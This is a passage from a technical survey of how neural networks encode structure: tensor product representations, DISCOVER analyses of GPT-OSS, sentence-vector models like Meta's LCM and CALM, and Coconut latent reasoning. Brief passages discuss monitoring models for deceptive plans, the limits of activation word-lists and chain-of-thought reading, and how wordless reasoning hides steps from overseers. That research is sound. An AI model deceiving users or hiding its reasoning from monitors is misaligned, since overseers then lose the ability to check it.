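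Exact recovery needs role vectors with at least as many numbers as there are roles. With more roles than that, unbinding returns a filler plus interference from the others. The code represents nested roles by multiplying role vectors together. In Smolensky's treatment of trees, the role "left branch of the right branch" is the product of the vectors for "left branch" and "right branch". The size of the representation therefore grows exponentially with depth. If the two basic role vectors have two numbers each, a position ten levels down needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers for every number in the filler. Related codes compress the product to the size of the original vectors, but Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations* that this adds noise, which a further process has to clean up.

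In 1990, networks were too weak to learn linguistic representations, but Smolensky predicted that explaining one that could would require this kind of analysis. Fernandez and colleagues found an early sign of this. They trained a small network on expressions such as "aa:A & bb:B", which means that aa fills role A and bb fills role B, and on queries about which filler has a given role. If the network represents an expression as a sum of vectors, one for each filler-role pair, then exchanging one pair for another should shift the total by the same amount, whatever else the expression contains. The shifts matched closely enough to separate these cases perfectly from unrelated ones. But the vector for two pairs was not the sum of the vectors for each pair alone, so a sum only partly describes the network's representation.

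### Fitting the code to a network

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to look for TPRs in networks that nobody designed to have them. They start with a finished network and leave its weights alone. For each input, they decide what the fillers and roles are. In the list Q M Z, for instance, the fillers are the letters and the roles might be first, second and third. Gradient descent then finds one vector for each filler, one vector for each role, a matrix W and a vector b, so that

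approximation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

is as close as possible to the network's own vector for that input. The matrix W is there because a network's vectors have a fixed size and may stretch or rotate the underlying code. Finally, the researchers measure substitution accuracy by giving the approximation to the rest of the network in place of its own vector. They count only outputs that are entirely correct.

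This could easily fail, because the formula fits only very regular codes. For example, if the roles are first, second and third, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. A network that assigned an unrelated vector to each list would violate every such equation.

McCoy and colleagues first tested small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They tested ten copies of each of four network designs on each task. The roles that worked best gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, so in Q M Z C the letter Z is third from the left and second from the right. With these roles, substitution accuracy averaged 97.3% for the worst of the twelve combinations of design and task, and more than 99% for each of the others.

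Two comparisons make it unlikely that DISCOVER would find a good fit whatever roles it was given. If every letter has the same role, the TPR amounts to adding up letter vectors. This approximated all the networks poorly except those trained to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. In another scheme, each letter's role was the letters immediately before and after it. This scheme had 729 roles, compared with 21 for counting from both ends, and therefore many more numbers to adjust, but it did worse.

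Good results with a set of roles do not show that the network uses all of them. For example, roles that count positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left, because the extra information could go unused. DISCOVER therefore shows that some TPR can replace the network's code, but not which is the simplest one that can do so.

### Sentences packed into a period

A large language model computes a vector for every token in every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the period at the end because that is where the model has first processed the whole sentence. They examined seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

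To check what the periods contained, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the period's vector. It reproduced every simple sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet", for every model and each of the five layers they tried. For lists of three to five nouns, its accuracy was usually above 85%. For complex sentences, with passives and subordinate clauses, it usually reproduced more than half word for word.

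The researchers then gave the decoder TPR approximations in place of the models' own vectors. With the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder again recovered the simple sentences perfectly. For lists, approximations with roles based on position from both ends worked about as well as the models' own vectors. These roles also gave close approximations for the complex sentences, clearly better than those from roles based on grammar. The vectors at the periods therefore seem to encode word order more than grammatical relations. A language of thought would require more than this, because the same grammatical relation can hold between words in many positions.

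The decoder often reconstructed the complex sentences much better from the approximations than from the model's own vectors, which it had trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of them from the approximations and 71% from the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's vectors follow a TPR only roughly. The decoder learned to rely on the TPR structure, so it made fewer mistakes when the structure was exact.

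The toy sentence shows how this could happen. Suppose the model stores "cats chase dogs" with the rows (2.1, 3) and (1.4, 1) instead of (1, 3) and (2, 1). Unbinding the subject gives (2.1, 1.4), which is closer to dogs than to cats, so a decoder would get the subject wrong. DISCOVER has learned its vector for "cats" from thousands of sentences, and such deviations largely cancel out across them. Its approximation therefore has the right rows, and the decoder gets the subject right when it reads the approximation.

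But DISCOVER, unlike the decoder, builds each approximation from the actual sentence, so it can put back a word that the period's vector had lost. The 96% therefore doesn't mean that the model's own vectors contain 96% of the sentences in full.

The approximation may also remove more than noise. DISCOVER gives each word a single vector, so it erases any difference between the "green" of "green apple" and that of "green pen". The decoder only had to return the word "green", so it could succeed without that difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such deviations might help a model combine strict rules with fuzzier statistical knowledge. If so, removing them would make the code easier to read but less expressive.

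### Replacing what GPT-OSS knows about its input

The experiments on periods show what a separate decoder can extract, but the language model itself might ignore it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks:

- doing short calculations such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- working out what a few lines of Python return
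- making a sentence passive
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a question

GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time on the logic problems, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the other four tasks. The researchers then replaced its vectors for the input, at every token in all 25 layers, with TPR approximations, so the model had to produce its answer from those. They kept the original vectors for instructions and other text that was the same in every example.

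Replacing a period's vector with a TPR had required one role for each word in the sentence. Here the roles had to allow for each token's vector possibly containing information about all the tokens before it, and the same word may matter differently to different tokens. The researchers' most successful roles combined the position of the word being represented with the position of the token whose vector represents it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" holds "spy" in the role of subject noun relative to the verb, while the vector for "poet" holds "spy" in the role of subject noun relative to the object noun.

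With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its original level on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Roles that let each vector hold only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information from several words. Roles tailored to the task did better than counting from both ends, whereas roles based on grammar had worked less well for the periods. The form of the code seems to depend on which vectors one examines and on the model's task.

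### Editing one part of a structure

Replacing everything at once does not show that the model treats the parts separately. In a TPR, changing one part is simple arithmetic. Turning "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" means subtracting cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object from the matrix, then adding dogs ⊗ subject and cats ⊗ object. The rows change from (1, 3) and (2, 1) to (3, 1) and (1, 2). In a real model, W spreads each part over the whole vector, so an edit changes every number by a precise amount.

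McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the networks' own vectors, using parts that DISCOVER had learned, and checked whether the output changed as if the input had been different. The small networks gave the expected output nearly every time. In GPT-OSS, the 31 kinds of edit tried across the six tasks succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. The table gives some examples.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
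| Change a number in a calculation, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the clever gardener" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

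After the first edit, the model should answer −34 instead of −14, so it has to carry the new number through the multiplication and the addition. Moving a relative clause sometimes required a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural. These edits succeeded, which is good evidence that the model computes with the edited structure, since a vector that only triggered particular words would not produce the right consequences. Most of the examples in the table are better than the average, though, so some of the other edits must have worked much less well.

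The edits also suggest that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads the word's place in the structure over the rest of the sentence. Changing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of later tokens. A person who corrected a fact in one place could therefore leave traces of the old arrangement elsewhere. The same could happen in a QNR that recorded the direction of a comparison in both its links and its embeddings.

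### Combinations that the method never saw

All of these results could still come from a phrase-book code. DISCOVER might have learned separate entries for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, despite the multiplication in its formula. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain combinations while fitting the TPR. For example, the fitting data might omit C in third place but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the network combines letters and positions by a general rule, the fitted vectors for C and for third place should predict the missing combination.

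They compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve. Suppose that three letters in a list are in positions where DISCOVER has never seen them. A guesser who had all the other letters right could arrange these three in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the guess would be right a sixth of the time.

When the researchers withheld more combinations, DISCOVER clearly beat this estimate on all but one type of small network, on the periods in all seven language models, and on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. As a check, they also built artificial codes with known rules. DISCOVER predicted the missing combinations only when a code had a general rule for binding.

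Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on small networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. Substitution accuracy averaged 94% on lists that contained a withheld combination. For three sentence-embedding models, the TPR accounted for 95% of the variation in sentences with a withheld combination, compared with 97% for other sentences.

The networks had seen the withheld combinations during their own training. So these tests show that the codes are systematic, but not that a network could handle a combination new to it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks are often bad at this. In one earlier study, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

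A network's code might be orderly only for combinations that appeared in training. Older word embeddings, for instance, roughly satisfy the equation king − man + woman = queen. But each word's vector comes from a lookup table, and training adjusts it only when the word appears. If the training text had left out "queen", the table would have had no meaningful vector for it. A learned knowledge representation would need to be orderly for new combinations too, because people and other systems would use it to express facts that nobody had expressed before.

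### What the researchers had to supply

DISCOVER relies on people to supply the roles, which they chose for each task using what they already knew about lists, grammar and Python. This was practical because every input followed a template, so each word's position in the structure was easy to determine. Nobody has a complete list of the roles in an ordinary newspaper article, let alone in a model's own plans. An earlier version of the method did learn roles without supervision, and McCoy and colleagues expect that broader inputs will require something similar. Broader inputs would also take more computing. Analyzing GPT-OSS on just six narrow tasks took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

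The method also describes only the structure of the vectors, not how the model produces them. Transformers usually have no component that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. The exact formula is uncertain too. A TPR with a suitable W can imitate a family of related codes, including the compressed ones, so the evidence supports binding by multiplication but can't show which of these codes the model uses.

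These experiments also don't show that the vectors can express more than words can. Each filler was a word, number or symbol with one fixed vector, so the approximations could express only what the original symbols did. The TPR formula itself would allow a filler for "more strongly" that varied continuously with the ratio between aspirin's effects on two enzymes, or a blend of several fillers in one role. But nobody has used DISCOVER to find such graded fillers in a language model.

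### Four research tools from one code

People usually study activations with tools that are not defined in terms of roles and fillers. Zhang and McCoy show that four of these tools can be derived from a TPR, which may explain why the tools work. They fitted TPRs to small networks and to the representations that three embedding models and three language models gave to 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef". They then built each tool from the fitted TPR and compared it with the ordinary version.

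The simplest is the vector analogy. If two sentences differ only in their subject, then in a TPR everything else cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

difference = W((new subject − old subject) ⊗ subject role)

The result is the same whatever the verb and object are. So the step from "the doctor will help the student" to "the lawyer will help the student" should also lead from "the doctor will see the patient" to "the lawyer will see the patient". Steps calculated from the fitted TPR led to the right sentence at least as often as steps taken from the models' own vectors.

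A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property, such as the subject, from an activation. In a TPR, one can identify the subject by undoing W, unbinding the subject role, and finding the known filler most similar to the result. All three operations are linear, so they combine into a single probe that needs no training of its own. For EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, it did so 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe.

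Undoing W is the difficult step. For the small networks, the TPR's matrix had 4,096 numbers and the network's vector often had only 256, so many different matrices would give the same vector. Zhang and McCoy used a standard technique to choose among them, and they say they have no principled explanation for why it works so well. This matters for readability because someone reading a model's thoughts would have to recover the words from the vector, whereas DISCOVER starts with known words and turns them into a vector.

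A linear probe can also fail to find information that a network's vector contains. In one network that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the probe built from the TPR did about as badly. Yet when the researchers replaced the network's vector with the full TPR approximation, the network still reversed 99.96% of the lists correctly.

Sparse autoencoders are the tool that comes closest to a dictionary of a model's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a list of feature strengths z, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

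z = ReLU(A h + a)

rebuilt h = B z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrices A and B and the vectors a and b are learned, commonly with the loss

L = (error in the rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. The list can contain thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one input. People work out what each feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

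Zhang and McCoy built a sparse autoencoder directly from the TPR, with one feature for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". They scored each feature by how often it was more active for a sentence that contained its concept than for one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. Features built from the TPR scored between 95% and almost 100%, depending on the model. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 73% and 98%. The comparison favors the TPR because the researchers specified its words and roles in advance, while the ordinary autoencoders had to find features without that information.

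The last tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. For example, when a model is completing "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", inserting an activation from a run that began with "the linguist" may make it output "linguist". Zhang and McCoy calculated the inserted activation from the TPR instead of copying it. Across layers and positions, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

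Despite these successes, the TPR itself fitted the language models less well than the embedding models. It accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation in the sentence embeddings, but only 64% to 74% in the language models' vectors for periods. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because the language models weren't trained to represent sentences in those vectors. A period's vector also has to help predict the next word, for example.

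For the same language models, the sparse autoencoders built from the TPR recovered 98% to 99% of the variation. These autoencoders can give each feature any strength, whereas a TPR of this kind can only include a filler-role pair or leave it out. Much of what the TPR missed may therefore be differences in strength along directions already in the TPR. Those differences might be irrelevant to meaning, or they might be the kind of detail that makes vectors more expressive than words.

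### Why a list of features lacks syntax

A sparse autoencoder might represent "cats chase dogs" with the active features "cats", "chase" and "dogs", but the list for "dogs chase cats" would be the same. Features such as "cats as subject" distinguish the two sentences, but each is a separate item in the list. The list doesn't show that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" involve the same animal, or that "cats as subject" and "dogs as subject" involve the same role. A person could therefore read each entry and still not know the grammar that relates them.

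*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies this problem in OthelloGPT, a small model that plays the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts, without seeing a board. Earlier researchers had found that its activations nevertheless encode the state of all 64 squares. A separate linear probe for each square can classify it as empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent. This gives 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, with nothing to indicate which ones concern the same square or the same color.

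Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 directions with a TPR in which squares are roles and the three states are fillers. The TPR used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It decoded the board state with 99% accuracy, matching the separate probes with 58% as many learned numbers. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. When the researchers swapped one filler for another, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares.

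They could also recover the original probes from the TPR, and they suggest that the directions people find in models may be projections of a richer structure. The recovery was almost perfect when each square had 64 numbers, but that is weak evidence, because each of the 64 squares can then have its own dimension and the TPR can just reproduce the separate probes. The 52-number version is more informative because the squares have to share dimensions, though they don't have to share much.

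A readable list of words drawn from a language model's activations can miss structure that the model has. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined a method that translates part of an activation into such a list in *A Bag of Concepts?*. The method gives each word in the vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model more likely to say that word, then lists the words whose directions are strongest at a given moment. Researchers have proposed using these lists to catch a model's unspoken plans. But a list with the words "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" could mean that the model intends to trick the user or that the user intends to trick the model, and only the first should worry someone monitoring the model.

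Dawlah and colleagues tested three language models on sentences in which the same two people exchanged roles. They varied the word order and grammar so that a person's position in the sentence did not reveal the role. A linear probe identified who had acted on whom almost every time when given the full activation. It did little better than chance when given only the part of the activation that the word list describes, and worse than when given a random set of directions of the same size. The design also included more flexible probes, because a linear probe can fail on a code that multiplies fillers by roles.

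They also removed the ten strongest word directions from the activations. In two of the models, this did no particular damage to the ability to track who did what. In the third, Gemma-3-27B-IT, it did, so the readable part may have some role in binding there. That model was the largest of the Gemma models tested and the only one whose name indicates instruction tuning, so the experiment could not separate the effects of size and tuning.

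## Language models that predict sentence vectors

An ordinary language model packs a sentence into the vector for its final period only as a by-product of predicting words. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), which takes in a text as a series of vectors, one per sentence, and predicts the vector of the next sentence. Its developers call each vector a "concept", although it usually stands for a whole statement.

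### The encoder, the predictor and the decoder

The system first splits a text into sentences and breaks up any longer than about 200 characters. An encoder turns each piece into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The predictor, a transformer, takes the vectors so far and outputs the next one, and a decoder turns that vector into words. To write a longer text, the predictor appends each new vector to its input and predicts the next. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", so the system can stop when it predicts a vector close to the one for that sentence.

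Only the predictor is new. The encoder and decoder come from SONAR, a space of sentence vectors shared by 200 languages, which Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) describe in *SONAR*. They started with a translation model, whose decoder could consult a separate vector for every token of the original sentence. They averaged those vectors into one and made the decoder work from that alone. The training loss was

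L = L(translation) + 0.1 × L(distance) + 0.01 × L(repair)

The translation term rewards the decoder for producing the right sentence in another language. The repair term rewards it for restoring a sentence from a damaged copy, which encourages vectors that keep details. The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimizing it pulls the two together. The other terms keep training from giving every sentence the same vector, which would also minimize the distance.

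The weights set a trade-off between preserving a sentence's exact wording and giving its translations similar vectors. Duquenne and colleagues also trained a version with equal weight on translating sentences and copying them. It copied almost perfectly, scoring 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping runs of words. But its vectors no longer matched across languages. In one test, the system had to find a foreign sentence's English translation among candidates that included versions with a changed name, number or causal claim. The copying version failed 65.7% of the time. The final SONAR encoder failed only 15.2% of the time, but its copying score was 32.4.

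The altered candidates resemble the false aspirin sentence with COX-1 and COX-2 swapped, so SONAR usually distinguishes such facts, but not reliably. The error rate falls to 9.3% for the 98 languages that two older encoders also cover. Giving translations similar vectors may also remove distinctions that only some languages make. For example, French has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and the distance term pulls sentences with either word toward the same English vector.

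### Why the average of two sentences is not a sentence

Suppose a story says that Anna heard a knock, and the next sentence is equally likely to be "She opened the door" or "She hid under the bed". For simplicity, let their vectors be the single numbers 0 and 1. If a model predicts 0, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, its squared error is always 0.25. Training to minimize squared error therefore favors the average of the two vectors, even though that average may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

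With the same uncertainty, a model that predicts tokens can give "opened" and "hid" a probability of 50% each and then pick one, but a model that predicts a vector has no list of all possible sentences to assign probabilities to.

Barrault and colleagues compared several solutions, using models with about 1.6 billion weights. The table shows how far the predicted vectors were from the true next sentence on a collection of web text. It gives this distance for the original predictions and again after the decoder turned them into words and the encoder turned those words back into vectors. It also gives an automatic coherence score, from 0 to 1, for stories the models wrote after further training.

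| Model | Distance from true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Coherence of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.279 | 0.273 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.938 |
| Quantized, predicting vectors | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.847 |
| Quantized, predicting entries | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary language model (1.4 billion weights) | – | – | 0.984 |

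Plain regression gets closest to the true vector, as it was trained to do. It loses this advantage when the vector is decoded into a sentence, and its stories are by far the least coherent. Both results would be expected if it predicts averages.

Diffusion, a method common in image generators, adds random noise to the true vector during training:

noisy vector = α × true vector + σ × noise, with α² + σ² = 1

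The model takes the noisy vector and the preceding sentences and predicts the true vector. It still trains on squared error, but the noisy vector now contains some information about which sentence is correct. In the example, pure noise contains none, so the best guess is 0.5. With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, a noisy value of 0.9 is about three times as likely to have come from 1 as from 0, so the best guess is 0.75. If σ is 0.1, the same value almost certainly came from 1. To write a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps. The random start and the noise added along the way determine whether Anna opens the door or hides, and the final vector is near one of the two sentences instead of between them.

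The quantized versions again let the model choose from lists of options. They approximate a SONAR vector as the sum of 64 entries, one from each of 64 learned lists of 8,192. The first entry is a rough match, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Each choice takes 13 bits, so the full code takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits. The decoder's copying score with these sums was about 70% of its score with the original vectors.

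These lists resemble the fixed vocabulary of embeddings that Drexler suggested, but people could not easily study them entry by entry because most entries are corrections to what earlier entries missed. The quantized models also wrote less coherent stories than the diffusion models. Barrault and colleagues suggest this is because SONAR was not trained to produce vectors suited to quantization.

### The seven-billion-weight model

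Barrault and colleagues then trained a two-network diffusion model with 7 billion weights on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or about 142 billion sentences, and trained it further to follow instructions. They compared it with language models of similar size on summarizing news articles from two collections. ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a summary written by a person. The fluency score, from 0 to 1, comes from a program that classifies sentences as acceptable English or not.

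| Summaries by | CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-L | Fluency | XSum: ROUGE-L | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM (7B) | 36.5 | 0.77 | 23.7 | 0.68 |
| Gemma (7B) | 31.1 | 0.96 | 18.2 | 0.77 |
| Mistral (7B) | 36.1 | 0.97 | 21.2 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35.0 | 0.97 | 20.4 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.85 | – | 0.99 |

The LCM matched the human wording best, but its sentences were the least fluent. It also did worst on an automatic measure of whether a summary captures the article's main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such measures may favor text written by language models, and note that people also scored below those models. That is a reasonable explanation for the fluency scores on CNN/Daily Mail, but not on XSum, where people's summaries scored highest for fluency. The LCM did less well on long documents of about 5,000 words. When it had to cut them to 5% of their length, it scored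 26.9 on ROUGE-L, compared with 37.7 for Llama.

Its most distinctive result is transfer between languages. The predictor had trained only on English, but it could summarize articles in 41 other languages because SONAR's encoder and decoder already handled them. It scored 30.4 on ROUGE-L in Vietnamese and more than 20 in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto. Across the six tested languages that Llama officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. Nearly all of that difference comes from English, where the LCM led by 23.5 to 20.7, and the two models were about level on the other five. The transfer is good evidence that the predictor learned something about meaning that does not depend on English words.

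### Vectors that break when decoded

A predicted vector is never exactly right, so nearby vectors need to decode into similar sentences. To test this, Barrault and colleagues added nine levels of noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and compared the decoded text with the original. They call a vector fragile if its text changes a lot. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and the most fragile 5% typically contained links, references, identification codes or numbers. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. "An IC50 of 3.5 micromolar" is a technical phrase that contains a number, so a small error in its vector might produce a fluent sentence with a different number.

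Training the decoder on noisy vectors made decoded sentences more resistant to noise and raised the score for copying undisturbed English sentences from 79.5 to 88.0 on one test set. Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, found that some of the numbers in a SONAR vector are especially sensitive to disturbance and can indicate decoding errors. They built an accurate error detector by checking whether repeated encoding and decoding gives consistent results. A reader could use such a detector to decide which decoded sentences to trust.

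### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) addresses the averaging problem by judging a predicted vector by the words it produces. It keeps SONAR's vectors but passes each prediction through the decoder and trains on the probability the decoder gives to the true next sentence. Dragunov and colleagues trained four kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the models' own stories out of ten. At the largest size, an ordinary language model scored 8.1 for coherence, SONAR-LLM 6.0, a diffusion LCM 2.9 and a regression LCM 1.3. The diffusion model did much worse here than in Meta's own tests, but these models were smaller, the grader was different, and Dragunov and colleagues were promoting a rival design.

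A larger SONAR-LLM still handled numbers poorly, finding an exact number in a long text 21.6% of the time. Training the decoder as well raised this to 41%.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller units. Its system, CALM, turns every four tokens into one vector. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover more than 99.9% of the tokens, but such vectors were so sensitive to small errors that training a model to predict them was practically impossible. Shao and colleagues therefore used 128 numbers and, during training, added noise to the vectors and hid some of their numbers and some of the input tokens. The decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of the tokens, and it could now tolerate some error in the predicted vectors.

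CALM avoids averages with a loss that compares several predictions for the same position:

loss = 2 × (average distance from predictions to the truth) − (average distance between predictions)

In the story about Anna, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. A model that predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time is also 0.5 away from the truth on average, but its predictions are 0.5 apart on average, so its loss is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second term rewards the model for predicting both possibilities instead of their average. It also lets CALM produce a vector in one step, instead of removing noise repeatedly as diffusion does.

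The next table compares CALM with ordinary transformers. BrierLM is a measure of how well a model predicts text, and higher is better.

| Model | Weights | Training computation (10²⁰ operations) | Computation per token in use (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Transformer, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
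| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM is slightly less accurate than an ordinary transformer but needs much less computation, especially once trained. It saves computation by predicting four tokens at once. With only one token per vector, it needed more computation than the transformer and did worse, so predicting vectors had no advantage in itself. The four-token unit is also arbitrary, so a vector might cover the end of one phrase and the start of the next. A person could decode such a vector without learning anything about how the model divides up its subject.

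Other systems learn their units. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* describes a model that learns where to divide a text, so its units vary in length and it can spend less computation on predictable passages. It used about 34% less computation when running and improved the average score on 12 benchmarks by 2.69%. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts entries from a learned vocabulary of larger units as well as the next token. Adding layers for these units raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on the number of layers. Both designs use the larger units to improve a language model, and their benchmark scores don't measure whether a person could tell what a unit means.

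Meta's *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) extends the sentence space, which now covers thousands of languages, along with speech, computer code and mathematical expressions. Code and mathematics may be a demanding test of such a space, since a single wrong symbol can change the meaning.

### Whether the vector holds more than its sentence

Like KBLaM's vectors, those from SONAR's encoder can't add facts that their source text lacks, but they can contain more information than the decoder recovers. When Duquenne and colleagues trained the decoder further and left the encoder unchanged, the copying score rose from 32.4 to 41.7. Either the vectors already contained some of the missing detail, or the decoder became better at guessing it.

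The predictor computes its vector from all the preceding sentences, so the vector could in principle express a shade of meaning that no single sentence captures. The regression model is a modest example. Its vectors were closer to the true next sentence before decoding than after, so decoding lost something, probably a blend of several possible sentences. Such a blend expresses uncertainty about what comes next rather than a more precise thought. The diffusion models' vectors were no closer to the true sentence before decoding than after, which suggests that decoding lost little that helped to predict it.

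SONAR-LLM's training could also produce vectors that represent several sentences at once. Its loss is lowest when the decoder gives each possible next sentence the right probability. For Anna's story, the best vector would make "opened" and "hid" equally likely after "She". Anyone who decoded it would see only one of the two and might conclude that the model predicted only that one.

CALM provides evidence in the other direction. Shao and colleagues first gave the predictor its own previous vectors as input, and it did noticeably worse than when they decoded each vector and gave it the four tokens instead. If the vectors held useful meaning beyond the tokens, the predictor could not make good use of it. They think the model has trouble unpacking such a compact code. Researchers could test the LCM in a similar way by decoding and re-encoding every predicted vector before continuing. If the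 text got worse, the vectors would be carrying something useful that their sentences omit.

People can read an LCM's output one step at a time, including its plans. Barrault and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict a vector describing the next paragraph's topic before writing the paragraph. This raised coherence slightly, from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5. The decoder can turn such a plan into an ordinary sentence, but nothing marks which of a sentence vector's 1,024 numbers represent aspirin, the enzymes or the comparison between them. A method like McCoy and colleagues' might find roles and fillers in SONAR vectors.

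The easiest way to edit a step is therefore to decode it, correct the sentence and encode it again. The predictor then continues from the corrected vector. Barrault and colleagues list such local edits among the design's advantages, but they did not test them with users. An edit like this would correct the direction of the aspirin comparison if the encoder keeps the two enzymes distinct. But it replaces the whole vector, so any information in the original that the decoded sentence did not express would also be lost. Allesiardo and colleagues have also tried to correct decoding errors by changing particular numbers inside a vector, which is closer to editing the representation itself.

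## Reasoning in vectors without words

A Large Concept Model can turn each of its steps into a readable sentence. Other researchers have trained models to use latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem by feeding its own vectors back to itself and writes out only the answer. The vectors might carry more information than words could, but a person who inspects the intermediate steps sees only numbers.

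### Why models write out their steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it outputs a token. Models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and reading them back as input. For example, a model asked how many times more potent aspirin is against COX-1 than COX-2 might write "30 ÷ 3.5 is about 8.6" before answering. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits chain of thought with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

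Companies also read these steps to check what their AI agents are doing, although the text isn't a complete record of a model's reasoning.

Writing reasoning out in words also discards information. The last layer produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from which the model picks one token that carries about 17 bits. When the model processes later tokens, it can still use the earlier activations in each layer, but only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer.

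### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the conversion into words. They called their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". If h is the last layer's vector at the current position and e(word) is the embedding of a word, the difference is:

written reasoning: next input = e(the word chosen using h)

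Coconut: next input = h

One special marker switches the model into this wordless mode and another switches it back. Because no step requires choosing between discrete words, gradient descent can adjust the whole chain.

But no one knows what the right vectors are, so a model can't be trained on them directly. Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors, one step at a time. Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. With two vectors per step, as in their arithmetic experiments, the training example changes as follows.

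| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | 2 vectors, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | 4 vectors, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | 6 vectors |

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at stage k, for a solution with M steps, as the average over the training examples of

L(k) = −log p(steps k + 1 to M | question, latent state k)

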